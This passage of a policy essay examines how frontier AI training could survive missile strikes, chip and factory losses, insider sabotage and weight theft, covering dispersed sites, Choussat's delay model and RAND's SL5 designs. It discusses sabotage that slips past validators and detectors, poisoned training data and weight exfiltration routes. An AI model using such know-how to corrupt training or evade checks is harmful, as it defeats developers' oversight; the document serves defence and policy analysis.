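The delay depends on when the attack comes. The table shows the delay to a 100-day run if the sites fail at the end of day 40, when 60 days of work remain.

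| Equal sites | Sites lost | Time for the remaining work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 times as long | 60 days |
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 times | 15 days |
| 5 | 2 | 1.67 times | 40 days |
| 10 | 2 | 1.25 times | 15 days |
| 23 | 2 | 1.1 times | 6 days |

With a single site, by contrast, the run stops until the company finds other chips, and how long that takes depends on what chips are available elsewhere in the country. A state would be risking a lot by carrying out two successful strikes on a great power's territory for a 40-day delay. The figures leave out the time engineers need to regroup, which could be a few days, since their saved copies survive at the other sites.

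A company could shorten the delay by bringing in other chips partway through. Douillard and colleagues tried this with a small model, doubling the number of chips for half of the computing. Training took 75 percent of the original time, the full speedup the extra chips should allow. Conventional training became slightly slower with the extra chips because moving data to them took too long. Their system could also mix two generations of chips in one run, so a company that had lost its best chips might replace them with older ones.

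The sites in Microsoft's network differ greatly in power capacity, however. If Atlanta stayed at its present 636 megawatts while Wisconsin grew to the planned 2,263, Wisconsin would have 78 percent of the pair's power. Losing Wisconsin would then make the remaining work take more than four times as long. Such a network protects a project much less than one with the same number of equal sites would.

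### What the sites share

Dispersed sites still depend on shared parts, most obviously the fibre between them. In Epoch AI's ring, data can go the other way round if one link breaks, but a second break splits the network in two. An owner can lay a second cable along a different route. At Epoch AI's prices, 1,100 kilometres would cost under $70 million, about 0.2 percent of the price of a gigawatt site.

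Training could survive broken links more easily if sites exchanged data less often. If five sites used Covenant-72B's compression on a trillion-parameter model, each would download about 0.9 terabits per round. That takes 9 seconds on an ordinary 100-gigabit-per-second connection, while the 30 steps of computing in each round take 150 seconds. The public internet could then serve as an emergency route, though Microsoft would have to be ready to change its training method mid-run, with some risk to the model.

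A central synchroniser is another shared part. Google's runs on ordinary processors rather than scarce AI chips, so a spare at another site would be cheap. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* proposes that workers mix their models approximately instead of synchronising them exactly, so that delays and failed connections do less harm. The method has been used to train models of only up to about a billion parameters.

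Shared software is harder to duplicate, because the sites have to run compatible versions to work together. OpenAI says that its Abilene site and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers use the same protocol for moving data between chips. This is efficient, and engineers at either company can fix a fault for both. But a flaw in the shared software, or one administrator with access to every site, could affect all the sites at once, however far apart they are.

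Training itself can also spread damage, because every site applies the averaged update, including any bad numbers that one site sends. Covenant-72B's participants were strangers, so a validator tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and the system scaled down unusually large ones so that no participant could dominate the average. Such checks would probably catch a broken machine or a clumsy saboteur, but a change that slightly improved the predictions while doing harm elsewhere would be much harder to spot.

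The sites also share a few suppliers of chips, transformers and cooling equipment, so a company that lost two sites would order replacements from the same factories that supply the other three.

Making the sites smaller reduces the harm from losing any one of them, but makes each more dependent on the others. The smallest in Epoch AI's plan has about 300 megawatts, or 3 percent of the total, so losing it would hardly slow the run. But that site alone would need more than 30 times as long to train the same model. If an attack cut such sites off from one another, the project could stop with all their buildings and chips intact.

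### Why the campuses keep growing

Companies still prefer giant campuses, even though Epoch AI's network adds little to the cost. Epoch AI gives several practical reasons. Links between sites add points of failure, software for a distributed run is more complicated, and laying cable across state borders requires many permits. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need constant data exchange and wouldn't work across distant sites.

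The difficulty of getting electricity is a reason to spread computing across several sites. Utilities often prefer several moderate customers to one very large one, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid can take over 55 months. Epoch AI cites research that found room for 76 gigawatts of new data centres on the existing grid if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest campuses they can get power for and to link them only when they need more power, most likely for projects above 10 gigawatts.

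Plans made in 2026 fit that forecast. OpenAI dropped an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and moved the capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. This achieves little dispersal, because OpenAI's largest new Texas campus, planned at 2 gigawatts, is just across the county line, and Microsoft has taken over a 900-megawatt site next to Abilene.

An owner worried about missiles would build more sites, of equal size and far apart, with links that don't depend on one route. Microsoft already has much of the technology for this, so a government could ask for a dispersed project without waiting for a breakthrough. It would have to ask early, because companies choose their sites years before the chips arrive, and they currently choose them for power and speed.

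## Replacing destroyed chips: a 2026 model of the delay from strikes

Losing two of its five sites might delay a dispersed project by 40 days, but a government willing to bomb another great power would probably attack more than two. Felix Choussat, who studies the geopolitics of AI, modelled how long the delay would be if an attacker destroyed up to nine-tenths of a country's AI chips, and whether attacking the factories that make new ones would add to it. He posted a summary of the full paper on the online forum LessWrong in 2026.

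He now works at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, but he built the model before he arrived. His biography in Choussat and Khoja's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) lists earlier fellowships in which he worked on "compute-based AI deterrence", and the paper presumably came out of them. Oscar Delaney mentored him, and David Abecassis and Adam Khoja, who take opposite sides on MAIM, gave him comments.

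### How the model works

The model starts with the amount of "effective compute" a country needs to train an AI of a given ability, such as one that does AI research better than people do. Effective compute accounts for both chips and software. If researchers find a way to train an equally good AI with half the calculations, each chip counts as two.

Choussat took his forecast of the world's compute from Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and used Epoch AI's data to divide it among countries and sites. China's share starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because he expects the United States to close off some of the imports, smuggling and remote access that China relies on. For software progress he used the AI Futures Project's model, in which more compute speeds up improvements because people and AI systems need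 chips to run experiments.

He then removed some of the chips, recalculated when the country would reach its goal, and compared that date with the original. He varied the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also hit the chip factories, whether the attacks continued, and whether the government afterwards gave the surviving chips to one company.

### What the attacks achieve

| Attack | Effect in the model |
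|---|---|
| Largest data centres only, with 50 to 90 percent of the country's compute | Very little delay |
| Chip factories only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, which shrinks as the country installs the chips it needs |
| Data centres and factories | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective until later in the race |
| Both, followed by the destruction of 90 percent of new compute each month | The longest delay |

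None of these attacks delayed superintelligence by more than three years when carried out in the last year of development. Choussat roughly estimates that kinetic attacks in general cause delays of one to five years, and concludes that they can postpone a rival's project but not prevent it. A delay of several years would require hitting several dozen targets, including data centres on the rival's own territory, and each target might contain several buildings.

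An attacker could find the big sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy. It gives no clear answer for 1,000 chips, and says that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the efficiency of the largest American sites, 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 8 megawatts. A country that lost every large campus would still have many small sites where it could run experiments.

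Choussat thinks an attack by China on the United States is almost infeasible, even though China has the stronger reason to sabotage its rival. China would have to destroy far more targets than the United States would, with armed forces that are much less able to reach across an ocean. It also depends on imported chips, so attacking the factories that supply America would damage China's own AI industry. If the United States then struck back in proportion, China would end up further behind than before.

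### Why destroyed chips come back

Most of the chips that a country will have in two years don't exist yet. If its installed compute triples every year, it will have nine times as much in two years, and today's chips will be 11 percent of the total. Epoch AI finds a similar pace at record-setting sites, where compute doubles every seven months.

A simple sum, separate from Choussat's model, gives an idea of the recovery time. Call the country's compute on the day of the attack 1. Without an attack it would be 3^t after *t* years, so the factories would have delivered 3^t − 1 in new chips. If an attacker destroys 90 percent of the old chips and leaves the factories alone, the country has

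0.1 + (3^t − 1),

which returns to 1 when 3^t = 1.9. That takes about seven months. If the factories' output also falls by 90 percent, the country has

0.1 + 0.1 × (3^t − 1) = 0.1 × 3^t,

which returns to 1 when 3^t = 10, after about 25 months.

The project may need more compute than the country had when the attack came. The table gives the delay, in months, in reaching several levels of compute.

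| Compute the project needs, relative to the day of the attack | 90% of data centres lost | 90% of factory output lost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 times | 3 | 21 | 25 |
| 10 times | 1 | 24 | 25 |

These figures ignore software and assume that factory output never recovers, so they exaggerate the harm from attacking factories, but the pattern is the same as in the full model. Bombing data centres causes a delay that soon fades. Bombing factories does the most harm when the project still has a long way to go, and causes no delay if the country already has enough chips.

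The largest sites matter less than their size suggests. The five largest that Epoch AI lists hold roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute, or about a sixth of America's. By the same calculation, the country would replace all five in under two months. Losing the largest site alone causes a delay of nearly four months by the measure used earlier, because that measure counts only the single biggest machine, while this one counts every chip in the country. A project that could train only on one huge campus would be delayed longer than the national total implies.

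Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides an independent check on the 25 months. It estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute and that this advantage is worth one to two years. A country that lost nine-tenths of its chips and nine-tenths of its new supply would have a tenth of the compute it had planned, so its delay should also be about one to two years.

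An attack that stops a project without destroying its chips causes even less delay, because the project restarts with more compute than it had before. Two models of voluntary pauses, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), include this effect. Suppose a project has a year of work left, can use new chips as they arrive, and loses its power supply for 12 months while deliveries continue. When power returned, it would have three times as many chips as when it stopped, and it would finish less than six months late.

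That is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI because it is dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes the AI Futures Project's warning that chips left idle under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended. Chips idled by sabotage would pose the same danger, and the people restarting them would be in a greater hurry.

### Handing the surviving chips to one company

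In peacetime, a country's chips are divided among several competing companies, which use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, a government could give most of the surviving chips to the company closest to the goal. In Choussat's model, that company receives 90% of both the surviving compute and any installed later, and uses all of it for research and training.

Giving one project most of the surviving chips nearly cancels the effect of an attack on both data centres and factories. Suppose the leading company owns a quarter of the country's compute and uses 37 percent of that to serve customers, the share the model assumes. This leaves about 16 percent of the national total for research and training. An attack then destroys 90 percent of every company's chips, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of what remains, or 9 percent of the old total. The country has lost 90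 percent of its compute, but the project has lost only 43 percent of what it had for research and training.

If the factories kept working, the company would be ahead of its original plan after about a month. If their output fell by 90 percent, the company would be about six months behind instead of 25. But a company that already owned half the country's compute would be 14 months behind, because it could take less from others.

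An attack on the factories alone could even speed up the leading project. In the same example, pooling gives the company nearly six times its previous compute and would keep it ahead of its original plan for more than two years. Choussat calls such attacks "involuntary industrial policy". He gives the example of China blockading Taiwan to slow American AI, which frightens the US government into giving its best company more chips than it would otherwise have had.

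The model treats the pooled chips as interchangeable, but they would be of different generations and in buildings owned by rival companies, often without fast links between them. Such chips can run experiments or generate training data, but training a single AI model across them would probably need a method like DiLoCo, which is unproven at frontier scale. The company's engineers would also need time to adapt their software to unfamiliar machines.

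Taking the chips would also disrupt the banks, hospitals and shops that rely on them. The disruption would resemble the Yandex outages, but it would affect a whole country and last as long as the emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets an American president require companies to put defence orders first. Seizing nine-tenths of the country's AI chips would go much further, and the companies would probably challenge it in court, though perhaps not in the first month after a missile attack.

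China might pool its chips even if it isn't attacked. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will build clusters of more than 100,000 chips so that at least one Chinese company can nearly match the American leaders. That would help China catch up, but it would also use up the reserve it could otherwise draw on after a strike. If its best project already had most of the country's chips, the remaining ones would be too few to rescue it. Clusters of that size are also easy to find.

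### What the model takes for granted

Choussat assumes that the victim keeps racing, which seems likely because players in Abecassis's exercises carried on after missile strikes and Iran went on digging after sabotage. But if the attacker offered a deal, a government might prefer it to a second round of strikes, and the delay would then last as long as the deal.

He also assumes that a government pays whatever is needed to stay on schedule, since he expects an attack to scare off private investors and insurers. Replacing ten gigawatt sites at Epoch AI's price would cost $380 billion, more than a third of annual US military spending. A government at war might well pay that, and state-backed companies in the Gulf kept building after Iran's strikes. But money is already a constraint in peacetime. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists the capacity of capital markets among the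 limits on AI's growth, alongside chip plants, lithography machines, electricity and skilled workers.

New chips also need a building to house them. The calculations above assume that the halls due next year open on time and that their owners can fill them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), using a detailed financial model of data centres, found that the time needed to get power affects a project's returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. After an attack, builders would compete for scarce transformers, and replacement chips might have to wait for a building, as Yandex's three surviving supercomputers did.

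Software makes a bigger difference to the delay. Suppose better methods triple the value of each chip every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold, and the attack destroys 90 percent of both chips and factory output. If software kept improving at the same pace, the delay would be about 13 months rather than 25. If it stopped improving, a project that was a year from its goal before the attack would need just over three extra years.

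The truth is probably somewhere between the two. An attack can't erase methods that researchers already know, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to look for more efficient methods. But companies increasingly use AI systems to do research, and those systems run on the same chips. A company that lost nine-tenths of its chips would also lose most of its automated researchers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) adds that a war could kill human experts, draft them or force them to leave their cities. Its forecast now looks far too sceptical about AI, but its list of ways war could slow research is still useful.

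The model leaves out hardening before the attack. If stronger buildings cut the losses from 90 to 50 percent and the factories kept working, the country would recover in about four months instead of seven. Protecting the factories would shorten the recovery far more, from 25 months to seven.

Hardening could do more harm than good if it slows construction. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, a hardened country that lost half of its chips would need seven months to recover, as long as an unprotected country that lost 90 percent but kept tripling its compute. The hardened country would also have had less compute before the attack. This objection applies to expensive measures such as burial, but not to cheap ones that cause no delay, such as shelters for transformers.

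### The factories

A country that can quickly replace or reassign its chips may withstand sabotage more reliably than one that protects them with concrete. But replacing chips depends on factories that are much harder to disperse than data centres. Choussat and Khoja call the global chip supply chain "the most fragile and specialized industry in the entire world", and say that either the United States or China could slow AI by imposing export controls or sabotaging key suppliers.

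Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips outside China but relies on other companies' factories, chiefly those of Taiwan's TSMC, to print the circuits onto silicon wafers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD estimate that making semiconductors can take more than 1,000 steps, and that some circuits need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Wafers and light-sensitive coatings come largely from a few Japanese firms. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on leading chips.

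The finished processor then needs memory that can feed it data quickly enough. Manufacturers stack memory chips, and a packaging plant mounts the stacks and the processor on a shared base. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make nearly all of this memory. TSMC does most of the packaging in Taiwan.

A plant can't ship a processor without its memory or its packaging, so the slowest step limits the whole industry's output. If packaging fell to a tenth of its normal rate, the world would get a tenth of the usual number of chips, even with the wafer plants running at full speed. Choussat counts fewer than about ten leading chip and packaging plants, and thinks losing them would remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers were unharmed.

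Harris and Harris expect that moving chipmaking and packaging from Taiwan to the United States will take years. They also worry that Chinese agents could hide faults or surveillance in components. That risk would grow after an attack, when hurried buyers would be tempted to accept unchecked parts.

This supply could stop without anyone bombing the plants. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* recounts that Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, said the company's factories would not work after a Chinese invasion and that "nobody can control TSMC by force". The factories need engineers, software updates and materials from several countries. China has reasons to invade or blockade Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, so American companies could lose their chip supply even in a war that was not meant to cut it off. Protecting data centres in Texas or Ohio would not prevent that.

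The industry also had little slack in 2026. Demand for chips far exceeded supply, according to the journal American Affairs. Memory was also short because AI data centres were competing for it with phone and computer makers. A government in an emergency could take memory from phone makers, much as it could take chips from banks. But the stacked memory that AI chips use needs its own production steps, and factories would need time to switch.

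Plants in the United States will reduce dependence on Taiwan only slowly. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there, although the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has said Arizona will eventually have about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity. Amkor, a packaging company, started building a plant nearby in 2025 and expected to begin production in early 2028.

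Wafers from Arizona give less protection than they seem to until the packaging plants open. After that, if a war stopped all chip production in Taiwan and the American plants kept output at 30 percent of the planned level, a country that had also lost 90 percent of its data centres would recover in about 15 months rather than 25. The memory would still have to come from abroad.

Stockpiling finished chips looks less promising. A reserve equal to a tenth of the country's installed compute, stored where no attacker could find it, would shorten the 25-month delay by only about a month. The stored chips would also lose perhaps a fifth of their value each year. Chips that serve customers are a better reserve, since they earn money until the government needs them. Stocks of chemicals, gases and memory would cost much less than finished chips and could keep a plant running through a short blockade,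 but they would not help if the plant itself were destroyed.

Striking the chip factories delays a project most when it is years from its goal, but few governments would start a war at that point, because there would be little proof of danger, and Choussat doubts that any would. By the time a rival could show that superintelligence was close, most of the chips would be in place, and the attacker would have to attack dozens of data centres instead. A war over Taiwan could come at any time, however, and would do the same damage to the factories whatever its purpose.

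At the pace of TSMC's first Arizona plant, a factory the defending government ordered at the end of 2026 would start production in mid-2031. If compute kept tripling, the country would by then have well over 100 times as much as it has today. A new factory would therefore help only a project still far from finished in 2031, so the plants already under construction in Arizona matter much more.

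## Keeping out spies and insiders: RAND's Security Level 5 designs

Destroying nine-tenths of a country's AI chips would take a war, but a disloyal engineer or a corrupted software update could ruin a training run without breaking any. Concrete and interceptors would not stop either threat. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges buried under metres of earth at Natanz. To keep out spies and insiders, an owner has to control who enters the building, what software the machines run and what data goes in and out.

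### What the five levels mean

RAND (2024) introduced its five security levels in a study of how to prevent theft of a model's weights (its parameters). Sella Nevo and his colleagues interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They defined each level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
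|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
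| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The number of layers matters only if they are independent. If an intruder has a one in three chance of getting past each layer, one attempt in 6,561 gets past all eight. An administrator who holds the keys to three layers has to get past only the other five, and succeeds one time in 243.

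RAND says only that SL5 could plausibly stop most such operations, and its experts disagreed about even that. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, assumes an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, which is less than 3 percent of the price of a gigawatt site.

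SL5 also puts secrecy ahead of keeping the machines running. Under RAND's benchmark, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a fault that had stopped the service. This makes sense for preventing theft, but a saboteur may want to stop the service.

### Running a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run inference. During inference, chips use a finished model's weights to answer questions, without changing the weights.

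The design divides the system into parts that share as little as possible. For instance, the part that receives questions need not have access to the stored weights. Data diodes connect the parts. These are links that physically carry data in one direction only, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Since an inference site must receive questions and send answers, it presumably needs a separate link for each. A hacker who sent malicious data inwards would get no reply along the same path.

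RAND also wants engineers to use formal methods on the most important components. This means proving mathematically that a component follows its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. But a proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification or prevent a technician from physically tampering with the component.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides co-written by RAND's Steve Comer, follows the same thinking. Comer and Young began with the losses an owner most wants to prevent, then removed every step and feature the site could do without. This left a data centre with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone can bring in. It works intermittently, and its users have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young compare it to a factory, and think that adding security controls to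 a general-purpose data centre achieves much less.

Such a site would suit an intelligence agency that can wait for its answers, but not a chatbot with a billion users. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects, and says that owners could build one now with proven technology. That claim covers only inference, but it is a big change from 2024, when RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible.

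Text answers also take up very little space, which makes theft easier to prevent. A site that produced a billion tokens a day, or about 750 million words, would send out around 4 gigabytes. If its hardware capped outgoing data at that rate, a thief who took over the whole link would need 500 days to remove a 2-terabyte, trillion-parameter model.

### Why training is harder to seal off

In synchronous training, each site sends an update as big as the model every few seconds. Any link fast enough for that could also be used to steal the whole model in seconds, so a cap on outgoing data low enough to protect the weights would also stop the training.

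The SL5 draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside one building and with no direct network connection to any other. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. The draft says that training across distant sites may then be infeasible. Its one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is that sites where models practise on problems could swap updates by courier once a day. If each training step takes 5 seconds, that means one exchange every 17,280 steps, whereas Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, exchanged updates every 30 steps.

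Compression doesn't solve the problem, because even with Covenant-72B's method, a site training a trillion-parameter model would send about 27 gigabytes per exchange, which would take nearly a week at 4 gigabytes a day. An owner who spreads a training run over several states to survive missiles therefore gives up one of the strongest defences against theft. The Task Force hasn't settled whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough against a state attacker. If they could, an owner might be able to have both kinds of protection.

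Researchers also need to adjust the code during a training run, and many want direct access to the model. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves and allows only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Experiments written by AI models would run outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

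The draft also sorts every job into five sensitivity levels, with fresh background checks every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the top level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and they would always have to go in pairs. A site with as many staff as Microsoft's in Wisconsin would need either many highly vetted technicians or many escorts.

### Theft and sabotage

Most of this work protects secrets. RAND's 2024 study explicitly left out attacks on a model's integrity and availability, including poisoned training data. The 2026 design covers integrity, but only for a model that is already trained. If a saboteur had damaged the model during training, a secure inference site would still run the damaged version.

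| Measure | Against theft of weights | Against hidden damage to a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Very strong | None |
| Shielding against stray radio signals | Useful | Very little |
| Isolated network | Strong | Strong against remote hackers, weaker against insiders and infected deliveries |
| Signed code and approval by two people | Strong | Strong, unless the reviewers miss the flaw |
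| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Useful | Useful |
| Screening of training data | None | Useful, but unreliable against skilled attackers |
| Repeating calculations on other chips | None | Good against faulty hardware, poor against bad code or data |

Signed code can be combined with attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to certify which software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how inference machines could receive the model weights only after proving that they run the expected code. Attestation would also reveal that a saboteur had swapped the training software, but not that a change approved through the normal process was harmful.

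Training data is probably the weakest point. Companies collect huge amounts of it from outside, and the SL5 draft proposes holding all of it in a separate staging area for automatic screening, with people reviewing suspicious items. But the draft acknowledges that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, thinks sabotage will become the greater danger as AI systems take over more AI research. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) described attacks that at first only make a project underperform and waste its resources. She didn't know whether a leading project that had been sabotaged would need days, weeks or months to catch up, or whether it ever could.

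### Catching hidden damage

Even without sabotage, chips sometimes return a wrong answer and report no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis by Meta that found the problem in about one machine in 1,000, and estimates that it will affect a large training run every week or two. The paper also reports that Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Sabotage could be mistaken for one of these accidents, but the accidents have also forced companies to develop ways of finding bad results.

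The simplest check is to compare copies of a model, which should stay identical during synchronous training. Engineers do this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of each copy's numbers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a real run in which hash checks helped engineers identify a machine that was silently making arithmetic errors. They isolated it and continued training. But hashes detect only differences between copies, so they miss a bad update that reaches every copy, such as one caused by malicious code or poisoned data.

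*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that running a detector at every step reduced training throughput by about 1 percent. When the detector raised an alarm, repeating the latest step returned training to normal. Over a 100-day run, the detector would use one day of training time, worth about $14 million in chip time at a gigawatt site.

Small errors are harder to catch. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested its detector on two small language models by deliberately inserting faults.

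| Numbers altered by the fault | Caught in Llama 3.2-1B | Caught in Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. A defective chip tends to repeat its mistakes, and even a detector that caught only 41 percent of faults would miss ten in a row about once in 200 times, if each detection were independent. A saboteur who knew what the detector examined would not behave like a defective chip, so these figures are too optimistic for deliberate attacks.

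Abecassis's answer to tampering, going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), works only if developers know which checkpoint is clean. *SCOUT* (2026) warns that hidden damage can get into recent checkpoints before a test exposes it, so restarting from the newest one may bring the damage back. It proposes repeating a range of calculations after saving each checkpoint and certifying the checkpoint only if they pass. If the problem is just a slow machine, engineers can safely use the newest checkpoint.

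Suppose hidden damage begins on day 40 of a 100-day run and engineers discover it on day 70. They lose 30 days if they can resume from a checkpoint from day 40 that they trust, or all 70 if they trust no checkpoint and have to start again. Hidden sabotage could delay a project by as much as losing two of five sites to missiles. Better detection would reduce the loss to a day or two and cost a tiny fraction of the price of a bunker.

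### What attackers have done so far

American agencies have found Chinese state hackers inside the utilities that data centres depend on. In February 2024 they announced that a group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, but China denies this. No one has publicly linked the group to a power cut, so the evidence that it gained access is stronger than the evidence of what China would do with that access.

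Attackers could also get in through building controls. Lee (2025) explains in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that large data centres increasingly use management software to track racks, power and spare capacity. Outside suppliers may also have access to these systems, which is why RAND's SL3 already covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. Lee gives the example of Bender, a German maker of power equipment for data centres, whose financial records were reached by criminals in a 2024 ransomware attack.

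The evidence of tampering with hardware is thinner. Lee also lists a 2018 report that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server boards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it and nobody has publicly produced such a board. The clearest case involving AI servers comes from a 2025 Reuters report that US officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments, and sometimes in the servers themselves, to catch smugglers sending chips to China. The trackers didn't affect how the chips worked, but anyone who can hide a tracker in a server might also be able to hide a more harmful device.

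An insider has already sabotaged AI training. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and later sued him for about $1.1 million. The company said rumours that he had affected more than 8,000 chips were greatly exaggerated. There seems to be no public case of a state doing the same, but many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most attacks by top states never become public.

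### How far companies have got

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' judgements. Anthropic says it meets its own ASL-3 standard, which should protect its weights against most attackers but isn't guaranteed to stop the most capable states.

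Even SL3 leaves gaps. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company released it to selected users. Using a model is much less serious than stealing its weights, but the group got in without defeating the company's best defences. RAND's researchers had warned that extra spending on one kind of security doesn't make up for weakness in another.

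The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to prepare, so they would have to be ready before that decision. Delaying the switch would let companies keep working quickly until the danger justified the inconvenience. But by then a foreign agent might already have a trusted job, and the software that companies move into their enclaves might already contain malicious code.

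In a 2025 essay for IFP, an American think tank, Nevo proposed a government-led "sprint". He thought developing the tools would take two to three years and building full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is roughly the price of one more ordinary gigawatt site. He wanted to start with small pilots that would run inference but not the main training of a model.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much SL5 would slow research. Thiergart thinks the strict compartmentalisation of information used in American secret programmes would reduce productivity prohibitively. She says government security clearances are too slow for the industry, and few top engineers would move to a desert to work beside their chips. Many are not US citizens. Protecting research ideas is especially disruptive, because an idea may fit in a few lines of code or in someone's head. RAND's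 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, treats compartmentalisation as the main defence and predicts that protection against the strongest states will require major sacrifices.

If SL5 slowed research by 20 percent, a project with 12 months of work left would take 15. The company would accept a certain three-month delay to avoid one that might never happen. If sabotage would delay the project by six months and SL5 were sure to prevent it, SL5 would break even when the chance of sabotage was one in two. The break-even chance would be lower if SL5 also prevented theft, because a rival that steals the model can catch up at once. The slowdown is partly why Hendrycks preferred to stop at the level that keeps out terrorists.

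Checks on code and calculations slow a company down far less than separating its researchers from one another. A company worried mainly about sabotage could adopt the SL5 draft's signed code and two-person approval, add verified checkpoints like SCOUT's, and let its researchers talk freely, though it would remain more vulnerable to theft.

### What the US government has asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others leading the work. The standards were meant to ensure that sites running AI models on the government's most sensitive data could resist the most determined and capable states. That is close to what RAND designed a year later. The request covers sites where the government uses AI and does not address how companies should protect the sites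 where they train it.

In July 2026 NIST, the US government's standards body, published a draft guideline on AI data centre security. It covers both training and inference, describes a typical AI data centre, identifies the main threats and suggests solutions. The law firm Wiley says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the draft concentrates on the computing environment: access, management, computation and data storage. Wiley advised companies to comment on the draft so that the final version leaves them enough flexibility.

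Others wanted the government to go further. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training sites are a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in one place, and that their owners must plan for hostile states and skilled insiders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that federal agencies map the sites' supply chains, discourage Chinese components and require owners to report security incidents.

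Companies can't do all of this themselves. The SL5 draft uses a version of the government's background questionnaire to vet people, but private investigators can consult only sources lawfully open to them, and the Task Force doubts that this is enough against a state. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for screening workers in a private industry. He also proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command stage attacks on important AI systems every quarter. The government would own the full-scale SL5 sites and private partners would help run them, much like the arrangement at the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. A foreign government might doubt that such a site was only protecting a company's property.

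## How rivals read protection: the dispute over missile defence

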